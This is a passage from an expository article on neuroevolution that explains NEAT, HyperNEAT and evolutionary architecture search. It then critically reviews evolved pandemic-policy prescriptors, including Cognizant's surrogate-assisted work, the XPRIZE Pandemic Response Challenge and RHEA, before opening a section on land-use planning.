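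N = 9: δ = 2/9 + 3/9 + 0.4 · 0.5 ≈ 0.76

N = 1: δ = 2 + 3 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 5.2

Stanley and Miikkulainen allow N to be 1 when both genomes have fewer than 20 genes. Their usual threshold was 3, so these two networks belong to the same species if N is 9 and to different species if N is 1.

If N is the size of the larger genome, two genomes can have at most 2N unmatched genes between them, so the first two terms can't add up to more than 2. Differences in structure alone would then never reach a threshold of 3. With N = 1, three unmatched genes and any difference in weights are enough to exceed it. Evolving larger networks with the full formula therefore requires a lower threshold.

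In each generation, NEAT compares every network with one randomly chosen member of each species from the generation before. The network joins the first species that is close enough, or starts a new one. NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species:

f′ᵢ = fᵢ / (size of i's species)

Each species gets offspring in proportion to the sum of its members' adjusted scores, which equals the species' average fitness. In a population of 150, for example, 140 networks might belong to an old species with an average fitness of 10, and the other ten to a new species with an average of 8. The old species would get 10/18 of the next generation, or about 83 networks, and the new one would get about 67. Without fitness sharing, the new species would get only about eight. The protection is temporary, because a species that hasn't improved for 15 generations can no longer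 reproduce.

### Starting small

NEAT starts with networks that have no hidden neurons, only inputs connected directly to outputs. Earlier methods often began with random structures, so the search had to tune many weights with no evidence that they were useful. Some of these methods penalised large networks to compensate, but the designer had to guess the right penalty. NEAT needs no penalty because networks grow only through mutations, and a larger network spreads only if it scores well enough.

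A useless connection can survive in NEAT if it does little harm or if its network is good for other reasons, so Stanley and Miikkulainen's claim that every addition is justified is too strong. They tested NEAT on exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. NEAT succeeded in all 100 runs, after trying 4,755 networks on average. One hidden neuron is enough for this task, but the solutions had 2.35 on average, and only 22 runs found the smallest network.

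Growth may also help a network keep old skills, as Stanley and Miikkulainen argue in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2004). A robot might avoid an opponent by dodging left, until its opponents start moving left too. If the network's structure is fixed, evolution may change the weights so that the robot dodges right, and the robot then fails when its opponents switch back. New neurons make it possible to add the second dodge and keep the first. In simulated robot duels, networks that could grow developed significantly more sophisticated strategies than networks with fixed structures. Mutations still change the old weights, though, so an old skill may not survive.

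### Double pole balancing

The main test in the 2002 article was a simulated cart on a 4.8-metre track. Two poles were hinged to the cart, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. The network pushes the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds, and succeeds if both poles stay within 36 degrees of upright for 100,000 steps, or about half an hour.

In the easier version, the network receives the positions and speeds of the cart and both poles. NEAT solved it after 3,600 evaluations on average. Enforced Subpopulations, an earlier method that evolves a separate population of neurons for each place in a fixed structure, needed 3,800. The difference between the two isn't statistically significant. A conventional genetic algorithm that evolves weights needed 80,000. NEAT's solutions had between zero and four hidden neurons, while the fixed networks had ten.

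A change in structure can produce a sudden gain. In the 21st generation of one run, a mutation in one species connected the long pole's angle to a hidden neuron that had previously received only the cart's position, and that species' fitness rose sharply. A younger species then combined the short pole's speed with the long pole's angle. It added the cart's position in the 28th generation and solved the task one generation later. This species made up only 38 of the 150 networks at the end, so the others had still had a chance to improve.

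In the harder version of the pole-balancing task, the network doesn't receive the speeds. It has to work them out from changes in position, which requires some memory of earlier inputs. A network could avoid needing that memory by shaking the cart rapidly back and forth, so the fitness function gave a weight of 0.9 to keeping the cart and the long pole still and only 0.1 to how long the poles stayed up. NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations on average over 20 runs. Enforced Subpopulations needed 169,466, and Cellular Encoding, which also evolves structure, needed 840,000.

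NEAT's fivefold advantage over Enforced Subpopulations comes almost entirely from getting stuck less often. Enforced Subpopulations restarted about four times for every solution, but each attempt took roughly 33,500 evaluations, nearly the same as NEAT. Stanley and Miikkulainen attribute NEAT's lower risk of getting stuck to its species, which explore several structures at once.

The NEAT paper takes the rival methods' results from earlier papers, which didn't report how much the runs varied, so its significance tests assume a similar spread. It compares NEAT only with other neuroevolution methods, because an earlier study had found these methods better than reinforcement learning at pole balancing.

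Winning networks in the harder version also had to balance the poles for 1,000 steps from at least 200 of 625 other starting positions. NEAT's winners succeeded from 286 on average, about the same as the other two methods, so a typical winner still failed from more than half of the positions.

### What each part of NEAT contributes

Stanley and Miikkulainen removed parts of NEAT one at a time and repeated the easier task. They gave each run 1,000 generations of 150 networks. Their averages leave out the runs that failed, which makes the weaker versions look better than they were. The last column below corrects for this by assuming that every failed run uses 150,000 evaluations and is then restarted.

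| Version | Evaluations in successful runs | Runs that failed | Evaluations per solution, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% | 3,600 |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% | 5,557 |
| Random starting structures | 23,033 | 5% | about 31,000 |
| No species, random starting structures | 25,600 | 25% | about 76,000 |
| No growth, ten hidden neurons | 30,239 | 80% | about 630,000 |

Removing growth from NEAT hurt its performance by far the most. But Enforced Subpopulations solved the same task in 3,800 evaluations with a fixed structure of ten hidden neurons. This suggests that NEAT's own weight search works badly unless the network starts small.

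The effect of species is harder to judge. According to Stanley and Miikkulainen, new structures can't survive without species, so they started the version without species from random structures. Because that changes two things at once, the fair comparison is with the version that also started from random structures but kept its species. Compared with that version, removing species raised the number of failures from one in 20 runs to five in 20, but hardly slowed the successful runs. Some of NEAT's solutions to this task had no hidden neurons, so a version that started small and had no species might have done reasonably well, but the article gives no results for one.

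The evidence for crossover is stronger because it comes from 120 runs of each version. Crossover reduced the number of evaluations by about a third. This contradicts the earlier view that crossing networks with different structures does more harm than good, though crossover mattered much less than starting with small networks.

### HyperNEAT: a small network that generates a large one

NEAT's genome has a separate gene for every connection, which is practical for dozens of connections but not for millions. If every neuron in one 100 by 100 grid connects to every neuron in another, there are 100 million connections. *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009) describes HyperNEAT, which uses an indirect encoding, in which the genome contains a rule for producing the connections.

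The designer first gives every neuron in the large network a position. For each possible connection from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂), the program feeds those four numbers into a small network, which outputs the connection's weight. The large network then attempts the task, and its score becomes the small network's fitness. NEAT evolves only the small network, which researchers call a compositional pattern-producing network.

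Suppose the small network computes w = 1 − |x₁ − x₂|. Neurons directly opposite each other get a connection of weight 1, and neurons half a unit apart horizontally get a weight of 0.5. The same rule can set the weights for a finer grid without any more evolution. These small networks typically combine several curves, such as a bell curve, which produces symmetry, and a sine wave, which produces repetition. Stanley and colleagues evolved networks with over eight million connections that could tell simple visual patterns apart.

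The encoding has trouble with tasks that need precise individual weights, because a mutation to the rule can change the entire pattern of weights. In *Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning*, Verbancsics and Harguess (2013) applied HyperNEAT to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which backpropagation reached 98.9%. They ran it 30 times, each for 2,500 generations of 256 networks. Guessing would classify about 10% of the test digits correctly. HyperNEAT on its own classified 23.9% correctly with an ordinary layered network and 27.7% with a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image.

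HyperNEAT then set only the earlier layers, and backpropagation trained the last ones. Accuracy rose to 58.4% for the ordinary network and 92.1% for the convolutional one. Some of that gain may come from extra data, because backpropagation used all 60,000 training images, while HyperNEAT alone had used 300 per run. Convolutional layers can also produce useful features with random weights, and the experiment did not test random weights in the earlier layers, so it is unclear how much of the 92.1% came from evolution.

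### Letting gradient descent train the weights

Dividing the work between evolution and backpropagation proved more useful for large networks than NEAT or HyperNEAT. Bohrer, Grisci and Dorn (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Neural Network Architectures Using CoDeepNEAT and Keras*, write that NEAT "did not age well". NEAT had succeeded on problems where small networks were an advantage, and had contributed to what was then the most accurate measurement of the top quark's mass. But image and text recognition need thousands of neurons and up to millions of connections, and evolution struggles to tune so many weights from scratch.

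In evolutionary architecture search, evolution chooses the structure and gradient descent trains the weights. The genome might specify the number of layers, what each one does and which layers feed into which. The program builds the network, trains it on examples and uses its accuracy on other examples as its fitness. Each candidate usually trains its weights from scratch, so it inherits only the design.

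CoDeepNEAT, which Bohrer and colleagues reimplemented, extends NEAT by evolving two populations. One contains modules, which are small groups of layers, and the other contains blueprints that specify how to connect the modules. CoDeepNEAT divides both populations into species, as NEAT does, to protect new designs.

Such searches take a lot of compute because every fitness score requires a training run. If training takes ten minutes, 1,000 candidates take a week on one machine. Even with reduced settings, Bohrer's group needed roughly six to twelve hours to complete a search on modest hardware, mostly to train candidates. Researchers have shortened the process by training candidates only briefly, sharing weights between them, or using a model to predict which designs will do well. A search that relies on such estimates may discard a design that would have been the best after full training.

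The best-known success is AmoebaNet-A, an image classifier that Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) present in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. Their program picks a few candidates at random, mutates the best of them and adds the child to the population. To make room, it removes the oldest candidate, even if others score worse. Training involves chance, so a mediocre design can score well once. But because every candidate is eventually removed, a design survives only if its descendants also train well.

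The largest version of AmoebaNet-A correctly classified 83.9% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with its first guess. This was a record at the time. Real and colleagues describe AmoebaNet-A as the first evolved image classifier to surpass human designs. However, it was only about as accurate as the best structures of the same size from other automatic searches, so the record depended partly on making the network bigger. In a controlled comparison on the same hardware, evolution found good structures faster than a reinforcement learning search, especially early on.

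Many recent searches use language models. A random change to a program's code usually breaks it, while a language model can generate a plausible variation of a network's code. But the model may favour designs that were common in its training data, which would narrow the search. Two papers at the main evolutionary computation conference in 2024 combined language models with evolution in this way. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) uses the family tree of earlier designs to guide the search. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) applies the approach to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. *EVOM* (2026) searches for structures for reinforcement learning systems in which one part picks actions and another estimates how good they are. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) and *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven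 Neural Architecture Search* (2026) also address architecture search.

Interest in combining language models with optimisation in general has grown quickly. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) selected 152 papers from January 2023 to September 2025, most of them from the last two years. This growth doesn't show that the resulting networks are better. Human researchers designed the transformer, the structure behind most large language models, and evolutionary search has yet to produce anything as influential.

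### What evolved structures look like

Networks from NEAT often look untidy next to human designs. A human designer usually arranges neurons in layers and connects each layer to the next. NEAT can connect any two neurons that aren't yet connected, so an input may connect both to a hidden neuron and directly to the output. The network may have no clear layers, and two neurons that seem to have similar roles may have quite different connections.

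Loops are common when a task requires memory. A network with a loop can respond differently to the same sensor readings, depending on what happened before. In the harder pole-balancing task, every solution that NEAT found had a connection from the output neuron back to itself. In 90% of these solutions, the connection had a positive weight, which made the network tend to keep pushing in the same direction.

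Some evolved networks also mix activation functions, the curves that neurons apply to their inputs. The original NEAT used the same S-shaped curve for every neuron, but HyperNEAT's generating networks combine several curves, and other methods set each neuron's curve by mutation.

NEAT's networks are often very small. Its solutions to the harder pole-balancing task had at most two hidden neurons. In one of them, a single hidden neuron with a loop to itself tracked how the difference between the two poles' angles was changing. This indicated whether the poles were falling towards or away from each other, so the network could balance them without computing each pole's speed. Stanley and Miikkulainen could explain this solution by inspecting the network, which would be far harder with thousands of neurons. Small size also makes it easier to prove things about a network, though loops and unusual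 activation functions make it harder.

Many evolved networks have few of these features. If evolution sets only the weights, as in the experiments with language models, the network's designers choose its structure. HyperNEAT's large networks usually have regular patterns of weights. Architecture search tends to produce large networks with recognisable layers, though often with many connections that skip layers.

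## How has neuroevolution been used to plan pandemic policy?

In early 2020, governments had to decide which schools, workplaces and borders to close, with little past experience to guide them. Epidemiologists call such measures non-pharmaceutical interventions because they involve no drugs or vaccines. A group at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin evolved small neural networks to recommend which measures to use. The networks had a fixed structure, so evolution only set their weights. The main difficulty was scoring the candidate networks without trying their recommendations on real people.

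### A predictor and a prescriptor

The group used evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription, a method they had published a few months earlier. It involves two models. The predictor takes a context C and a set of actions A, and forecasts the outcomes O. The prescriptor takes only the context and recommends actions:

predictor: P_d(C, A) = O

prescriptor: P_s(C) = A

In a pandemic, the context could be a country's case numbers over the last three weeks, the actions could be its restrictions, and the outcomes could be later cases and the cost of the restrictions. The surrogate is a predictor trained on historical records by gradient descent, and its forecasts serve as fitness scores for the evolving prescriptors.

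The complete method is a loop:

1. Train the predictor on historical data.
2. Evolve prescriptors, using the predictor to score them.
3. Apply the best prescriptor in the real world.
4. Add the observed outcomes to the data.
5. Repeat.

Steps 3 and 4 matter because evolution often finds actions that nobody has tried, and the predictor has the least data about those. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that an unusual combination of closures will work, trying the combination produces the data that correct it. According to *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription*, retraining also helps because successive predictors make somewhat different errors, so a prescriptor that scores well against several of them is less likely to depend on the errors of one.

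In a pandemic, making these corrections would harm people's health. A simulator avoids this harm. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) applies its best evolved networks to a hydraulic simulation of a water system, then retrains the predictor on a mix of old and new data.

### Selecting for two goals at once

Pandemic policies have at least two goals, to reduce cases and to avoid unnecessary restrictions. Suppose a predictor gives three invented policies these scores, where a higher stringency means stricter measures:

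| Policy | New cases per day | Stringency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 18 |
| B | 500 | 10 |
| C | 600 | 12 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. B dominates C because it leads to fewer cases with milder restrictions. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so these two form the Pareto front. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether preventing 300 cases a day is worth eight more points of stringency.

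The group selects candidates with NSGA-II, a standard algorithm based on non-dominated sorting. The program gives rank 1 to every candidate that no other candidate dominates, then sets these aside and repeats the process with the rest for rank 2 and so on. Here A and B have rank 1 and C has rank 2. Candidates with a better rank are more likely to reproduce. Ties go to candidates with few close neighbours, which keeps the front spread out.

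A simpler approach is to combine the goals into one total, such as cases plus 50 times stringency. A then scores 1,100 and B scores 1,000, so B wins with the lower total. If the weight is 20 instead of 50, A wins with 560 to B's 700. Some trade-offs never win, whatever the weight. For example, nothing dominates a fourth policy with 360 cases and a stringency of 15, but it beats A only if the weight is above 53 and B only if the weight is below 28, so no weight makes it the best of the three.

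### Forecasting the cases

Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, applied the method to COVID-19. Their data came from an Oxford University project that recorded daily cases and government measures in most countries. They used eight measures: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, limiting gatherings, closing public transport, telling people to stay at home, and restricting travel within and between countries. Each measure had levels from 0 up to a maximum of 2, 3 or 4, depending on the measure. For schools, level 1 was a recommendation to close, level 2 closed some schools, and level 3 closed them all.

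The data had many faults. Countries tested and reported differently, some set their restrictions region by region, and about two weeks passed between an infection and its detection. The group predicted cases rather than deaths because case numbers were larger and changed more smoothly, even though deaths are generally considered more reliable.

The predictor forecasts R, the factor by which new cases, averaged over a week, change from one day to the next. A separate correction accounts for people who have already had the disease. R comes from two recurrent networks of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), which carry information forward from day to day:

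R = (1 − g(A)) · h(r)

The first network, g, takes the last 21 days of restrictions as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how much they slow the spread. The second, h, takes the last 21 values of R and estimates how fast the disease would grow without the restrictions. The predicted R is h × (1 − g), so if h is 1.2 and g is 0.25, R is 0.9 and new cases fall by 10% a day. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each predicted R back in as an input.

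The group constrained g so that a stricter measure can never increase the predicted growth. This rules out the error described earlier, in which a model learns from the data that closing schools increases hospital admissions. However, the model can still get the size of each effect wrong. Many governments closed schools and workplaces within days of each other, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each closure contributed.

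To measure accuracy, the group trained the predictor on data up to 6 May 2020 and tested it on the next two weeks, in the 20 countries with the most cases. They compared it with four standard methods:

| Method | Average error, as a share of actual cases | Total error in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent predictor | 42% | 154,194 |
| Linear regression | 64% | 176,070 |
| Support vector regression | 71% | 280,731 |
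| Random forest | 95% | 221,308 |
| Ordinary neural network | 247% | 1,089,126 |

In a country with 10,000 new cases over the two weeks, an average error would be 4,200 cases. Miikkulainen's group said the data-driven approach worked surprisingly well. It beat the alternatives, but those ran with default settings and none was an epidemiological model.

The advantage came from chaining forecasts over two weeks. For forecasts one day ahead, the average error in R was 0.510, hardly better than the random forest's 0.512. Both errors are very large for a number usually near 1, and probably reflect some extreme values in the reported data. In a separate analysis, the group kept the 17 countries with the most accurate predictions, removed outlying days, and got an error of 0.034.

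Evolution scored each prescriptor on forecasts covering 180 days, but the predictor had been tested over only two weeks. If the true R is 1.00 and the predictor consistently gives 1.02, its forecast of daily cases is 32% too high after 14 days and about 35 times the true number after 180 days, unless immunity slows the growth first. The test also compared forecasts with cases under measures that governments had adopted, so it couldn't show how accurate the predictor was for new combinations.

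### The evolved policies

Each prescriptor had 21 inputs for recent values of R, 32 hidden neurons, and one output for each of the eight measures. It had 968 weights and biases in total. The program rounded each output to one of the allowed levels.

The search started with 250 random networks and ran for 110 generations, which took about three days on one computer. In each generation, the program kept the best 6% and replaced the rest with offspring. Crossover took each weight from one of two parents, and mutation multiplied some weights by random factors close to 1. Every candidate set the restrictions for 180 simulated days in the 20 countries with the most deaths. It received one score for average predicted cases and another for average stringency, which was the sum of the eight restriction levels. By the end, the predictor had made over 90 million one-day forecasts.

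The policies on the resulting front ranged from one that set every measure to its maximum to one that lifted everything, under which predicted cases rose sharply. A policy from the middle, applied to Italy in May 2020, lifted most restrictions and allowed some public events but kept schools and workplaces closed. Predicted cases fell only slightly more slowly than under full restrictions. Policies for Brazil, Iran and the United States also kept restrictions on schools and workplaces while relaxing others.

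Miikkulainen and colleagues concluded that schools and workplaces mattered most, and suggested that long indoor contact spreads the virus more than brief encounters do. That is plausible, but the result also depends on how they weighted the restrictions. Closing every school added three points to stringency, while closing the borders completely added four. Under this scoring, evolution selects the measures that reduce predicted cases most per point. If a point of school closure were weighted several times as heavily as a point of travel restriction, to reflect lost education, the search might keep schools open. They acknowledged that total stringency was only a rough proxy for economic cost.

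Researchers also applied the evolved policies to past dates. On 16 March 2020, the United Kingdom was only recommending that people work from home and that organisers cancel public events. One evolved policy would have closed schools that day, and the predictor forecast far fewer cases under that policy, even without a full lockdown. However, the predictor was trained on data that didn't exist in March, so nobody could have received this advice in time.

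For Italy, the predictor forecast far fewer cases under the March lockdown than occurred. The group suggested that Italians may not have followed the rules closely at that stage, or that the population was older and more susceptible. Whatever the cause, a predictor that overestimates the effect of a lockdown will score strict policies too highly.

### Were the alternating closures a discovery?

One policy for the United States switched from week to week between opening workplaces and partly closing them. Miikkulainen and colleagues called this a creative and surprising solution, and cited epidemiological work that had considered similar schedules. They also pointed out that this was the only creative option the network had. It couldn't recommend better ventilation, outdoor classes or a mixture of remote and in-person work.

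The set-up made alternation likely even if it had no merit. Because levels had to be whole numbers, a network could only achieve an average workplace level of 1.5 by switching between 1 and 2. The network's only input was recent case growth, which could also cause switching. Tighter restrictions reduce growth, which can lower an output enough for the program to round it down to a milder level. Growth then rises, and the restriction returns. The score also didn't penalize switching, although parents and employers would have found it disruptive.

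Alternation therefore looks more like a by-product of coarse options than a discovery about pandemics. Repeating the search with finer levels and a penalty for each change would test this better. Alternation may still have been useful, because it suggested that a partial restriction would be a good compromise, which people could then turn into a practical policy. Even if alternation persisted in the new search, the forecasts behind it would be uncertain, because the predictor's training data probably included few examples of it by May 2020.

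Miikkulainen's group wrote that step 3, applying the system's recommendations in the real world, was missing because no government had made the system part of its decision making. The group could still retrain the predictor on new data from governments' own decisions, but such data rarely cover the unusual policies that evolution finds. A public demonstration let visitors pick a country and a trade-off and see the recommended measures. It was updated daily from May 2020 to December 2022, according to slides from AI for Good, a United Nations platform.

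The group called the work a proof of concept and cautioned that it could not yet reliably show, for example, that a country could safely lift a specific restriction on a given date.

### The XPRIZE competition

The paper led to an international competition, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Can computer models select the best public health interventions for COVID-19*. XPRIZE, an organisation that runs contests with large cash prizes, launched the $500,000 Pandemic Response Challenge with Cognizant in November 2020. According to Cognizant's *The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge*, teams first built predictors, and the best teams then built prescriptors in January and February 2021.

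Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024) report in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* that 102 teams from 23 countries entered the competition. Pennic (2021) gives 104 teams from 28 countries, 48 of which reached the final round, in a press report from the time, *Cognizant and XPRIZE Announce Finalists For $500k COVID-19 Pandemic Response Competition*.

The contest added four measures to the original eight: public information campaigns, testing, contact tracing and face coverings. The 12 measures can be combined in 7,776,000 ways on a single day, which gives about 10⁶²⁰ schedules for 90 days. Each prescriptor also received the relative cost of every measure in a region, so it could take into account that closing public transport costs more in London than in Los Angeles. This was a clear improvement on treating every point of stringency as equally costly.

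No region could follow several teams' plans at once, so the organisers scored the plans with a standard predictor similar to the one from 2020. Outsourcing Today's *Xprize and Cognizant announce grand prize winners in pandemic response challenge* reports that an independent panel of academics, epidemiologists, pandemic specialists and AI experts judged the entries. The judges also saw how much each team's policies contributed to a "super-prescriptor" that the organisers evolved from all the entries.

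A team from Valencia, Spain, won first place, and JSI vs COVID, from Ljubljana, Slovenia, came second. Each team received $250,000. XPRIZE describes the tests as "what-if" scenarios, so the teams won their prizes for predicted results.

In *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues explain that the Valencia team did not use neuroevolution for its prescriptor, although the organisers had recommended it. The team noticed that when the same measures stayed in force for about 21 days, predicted growth settled at the same value in every region, so it could calculate the long-run effects of 54,652 combinations in advance. For each region, the program then looked up the combinations with the best trade-offs. It also used a second method that turned on measures in order of importance divided by cost.

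The researchers' final schedules kept each set of measures for at least 14 days. Among good plans, they preferred those with fewer changes because every change disrupts society. This approach differs greatly from the alternating closures.

Lozano and colleagues also found that workplace and school closures were the most important measures for predicting growth. This doesn't independently confirm the 2020 result, because they analysed the output of the organisers' predictor, which had a similar design and learned from the same data source.

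Other finalists used various methods. In *Model-based Prediction and Optimal Control of Pandemics by Non-pharmaceutical Interventions*, Sameni (2021) combined an epidemiological model with optimal control, a branch of mathematics for finding the best course of action over time. He minimised a weighted total of infections and costs, then varied the weight to show the trade-offs between them. Some entrants used evolutionary algorithms, as Meyerson and colleagues note, though not necessarily to evolve neural networks. XPRIZE's announcement, *Pandemic Response Challenge*, describes the Slovenian team's predictor as a combination of an epidemiological model and machine learning, but doesn't name the method behind the team's prescriptions.

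### What officials received

Cognizant (2021) noted when announcing the winners that the Valencia team had worked with the regional government since March 2020. XPRIZE credits the team with predicting a major surge and helping officials respond effectively. Lozano's group give a narrower account, in which they shared their predictor's forecasts with the president of the Valencian government during the third wave, which began just after Christmas 2020. They describe the forecasts as very accurate and valuable.

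The Valencian team doesn't report an error for Valencia or name a decision that its forecasts changed. Across all regions, its predictor had an average error of 126 cases per 100,000 people over three weeks and 804 over 180 days. The organisers' predictor, which was used to score policies in the contest, had errors of 158 and 935. The team's forecasts were therefore more accurate on average, but still far from exact over six months.

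The government's use of the prescriptor is much less certain. Lozano and colleagues list its development within the government as future work and say they couldn't compare its recommendations with real outcomes. The team's coordinator, Nuria Oliver, was also a commissioner in the president's office. That probably made it easier for the forecasts to reach decision makers, but also means the positive account comes from people involved in the advice.

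Contestants' programs generated plans for 235 regions, including Iceland. Neither Lozano's group nor Meyerson's describes Icelandic officials receiving those plans or acting on them, so Iceland's inclusion in the contest is not evidence that it took advice from an evolved network.

### Evolving the contestants' policies

After the contest, Meyerson and colleagues used evolution to combine the entries, in a framework they call RHEA (Realizing Human Expertise through AI). It has four steps: define the problem, gather experts' solutions, convert them into neural networks, and evolve those networks.

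They first demonstrate the idea on an invented problem in which most combinations of measures are worthless. One expert has found that measures 1 and 2 together are worth 1 point in situation X, and another that measures 3, 4 and 5 together are worth 1 point in situation Y. Combining all five is worth 2 points in situation X, and a mutation that adds measure 6 raises this to 3. The same six measures are worth 4 points in situation Y, and dropping measure 5, which is now redundant, raises this to 5.

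RHEA found every best trade-off in all its trials. Evolution from random policies often failed even with only ten measures, because partial combinations usually scored nothing. The example shows how combining ideas can work, but the researchers designed it so that the experts already had most of the necessary pieces. Real experts' ideas might not combine as well.

For COVID-19, researchers started with the 169 prescriptors that teams had submitted. These included decision rules, statistical models and epidemiological models, which crossover can't combine directly. The researchers therefore used gradient descent to train a separate network to imitate each prescriptor from 212,400 examples of its recommendations, a process called distillation.

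The 169 copies and 31 random networks made up the first population. Evolution was run ten separate times, for 100 generations each. The networks had to set restrictions for 90 days from 12 February 2021 in the 20 regions with the most deaths, and the contest's standard predictor provided the scores.

Crossing separately trained networks could cause the competing conventions problem, where the child loses skills that both parents had. Meyerson's group found that the stringency of a child's policies usually fell between that of its parents' policies, which suggests that crossover often blended their behaviour. But a badly scrambled network could also prescribe policies of intermediate stringency, so the improvement in final scores is better evidence that at least some crosses worked.

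The evolved policies dominated about 75% of the policies on the copies' Pareto front. They also did better than policies evolved from random networks. To estimate which policies officials would prefer, the group found the policy on the combined front nearest to each level of stringency that governments had actually chosen. That policy almost always came from RHEA. This calculation assumes that officials care only about stringency and predicted cases, and no officials took part in it.

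Some teams with unremarkable scores contributed a lot to the final policies, and the contributions were similar across the ten runs. This supports the group's argument for gathering ideas widely, because a contest that kept only the top few entries would have lost some useful material.

The group compared RHEA with copies of the human experts' programs, not with the originals, which weakens the comparison. When the group ranked the originals and the copies by cases or by cost, the correlation between the rankings was only about 0.7, so some of RHEA's improvement may just have restored what the copying lost. Evolution had also optimised RHEA's policies for the 20 regions and the dates that the group appear to have used in the comparison, while the contestants had built theirs for general use.

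The scoring also relied entirely on a predictor, so a policy could score well partly because of the predictor's errors. The best policies tended to use fewer kinds of measures but change them more often, sometimes in weekly cycles. Portugal and France had used weekly cycles for a time, so such plans are possible. But RHEA's score, like the 2020 study's, counted every point of stringency equally and included no penalty for changing measures.

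Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say real use would require human oversight, uncertainty estimates and costs specific to each region. They also say they hadn't yet tested the policies with users. They have continued the work through Project Resilience, which applies the approach to other global problems.

### A policy evolved against an epidemiological model

Researchers outside Cognizant have also evolved pandemic policies. Saeidpour and Rohani (2021), in *Optimal Non-Pharmaceutical Intervention Policy for COVID-19 Epidemic via Neuroevolution Algorithm*, scored theirs with an epidemiological model of the United Kingdom. Its equations track how many people are susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered or in intensive care. For example, the number of susceptible people, S, changes according to

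dS/dt = −(1 − c) · βSI/N

Here, I is the number of infectious people, N is the population, β is the transmission rate, and c is the reduction in transmission. If c is 0.33, new infections occur a third more slowly than without restrictions. Each day, the policy network takes the state of the epidemic as input and outputs c. The program evolved 256 networks at a time for 2,000 generations, using mutation without crossover.

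The network's reward for each day was

reward = α₁ · (recovered/N) − α₂ · (intensive care patients over capacity/N) − α₃ · c

The best policy cut transmission by 33% from 1 March 2020, raised the cut to 54% by mid-May, and then relaxed gradually until June 2021. It kept intensive care use close to, but not above, the capacity of 4,074 beds. With no restrictions, demand for beds in the model exceeded capacity for 67 days. Starting the policy later generally made the epidemic last longer.

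Saeidpour and Rohani also tested whether evolution had found a near-optimal policy. Using a slightly simpler reward, they calculated the best policy with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in optimal control, and the evolved policy was very similar. The Cognizant networks could not be checked this way because nobody had calculated the best policy against their predictor.

However, a policy can be close to optimal for a questionable goal. The first term rewards infections, because more people recover when more people catch the disease. The purpose was to reach herd immunity without overwhelming hospitals, but deaths have no term of their own. When α₃, the weight on restrictions, was above 10⁻⁴, the best policy became either to suppress the epidemic quickly or to do nothing. Saeidpour and Rohani note that countries that suppressed the virus early had better health and economic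 results.

The transmission assumptions in Saeidpour and Rohani's epidemiological model are explicit, so an expert can dispute a particular number, which is harder with the weights of the LSTM in the Cognizant study. But their policy specifies only an overall reduction in transmission, so officials must work out which closures would achieve it. Saeidpour and Rohani also assume that officials know exactly how many people are susceptible or infected and that the public complies perfectly. They acknowledge that neither assumption is realistic.

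### How could anyone show that the advice saved lives?

Researchers could start by testing the policies with predictors that weren't used to evolve them, including epidemiological models. If a policy performed well only under the predictor used to select it, officials would have little reason to trust it. Researchers could also publish forecasts before governments change their restrictions, then compare the forecasts with what happens. This would test how accurate the predictor is when policy changes, which matters more here than its accuracy when policy stays the same.

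Even an accurate forecast saves lives only if it changes what officials do, so showing that advice saved lives also requires evidence about their decisions. In Valencia, for example, it would help to have a record of what the government planned before it saw the forecasts and what it did afterwards.

The strongest evidence would come from a trial that gave the recommendations to randomly chosen regions. The other regions would receive only forecasts from the same predictor, because otherwise any benefit might come from the forecasts alone. Researchers would then compare deaths from all causes and harms such as lost schooling and income. The regions would need to be large or well separated, since infections cross borders, and numerous enough to distinguish an effect from chance. Such a trial would be difficult to organise during an emergency. A government could instead introduce the system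 region by region in a random order, which would still allow a comparison and eventually give every region the advice.

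## What has it found on land use, climate and food?

After its pandemic work, the Cognizant group applied the same method to land use. Clearing a forest for crops releases carbon from the trees and soil, and letting forest grow back takes carbon out of the air. In *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution*, Young, Francon and colleagues (2023) evolved small networks that recommend changes in land use for a particular place. The journal version in *Environmental Data Science* (Young, Francon and colleagues, 2025) has the same figures.

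Unlike in the pandemic, the researchers could in principle check an unusual recommendation without carrying it out, because an existing carbon model can calculate the effects of land-use changes that no country has tried.

### The land and the carbon model

The land-use records divide the world into cells of 0.25 by 0.25 degrees. A cell on the equator is about 28 kilometres wide and covers roughly 770 square kilometres. For each year, the records give the share of the cell that each of eight types of land occupies:

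| Type of land | Can a policy change it? |
|---|---|
| Primary forest, undisturbed by people since the records begin | no |
| Other primary vegetation | no |
| Urban areas | no |
| Secondary forest, recovering from logging or farming | yes |
| Other secondary vegetation | yes |
| Crops of all kinds | yes |
| Managed pasture | yes |
| Range, meaning natural land with grazing animals | yes |

A policy can't change the amount of primary vegetation, because nobody can replant it once it is gone, or of urban area, because other people plan cities for other reasons. It can only redistribute land among the last five types. For example, if a cell is 40% crops and 20% secondary forest, a policy could make it 30% of each.

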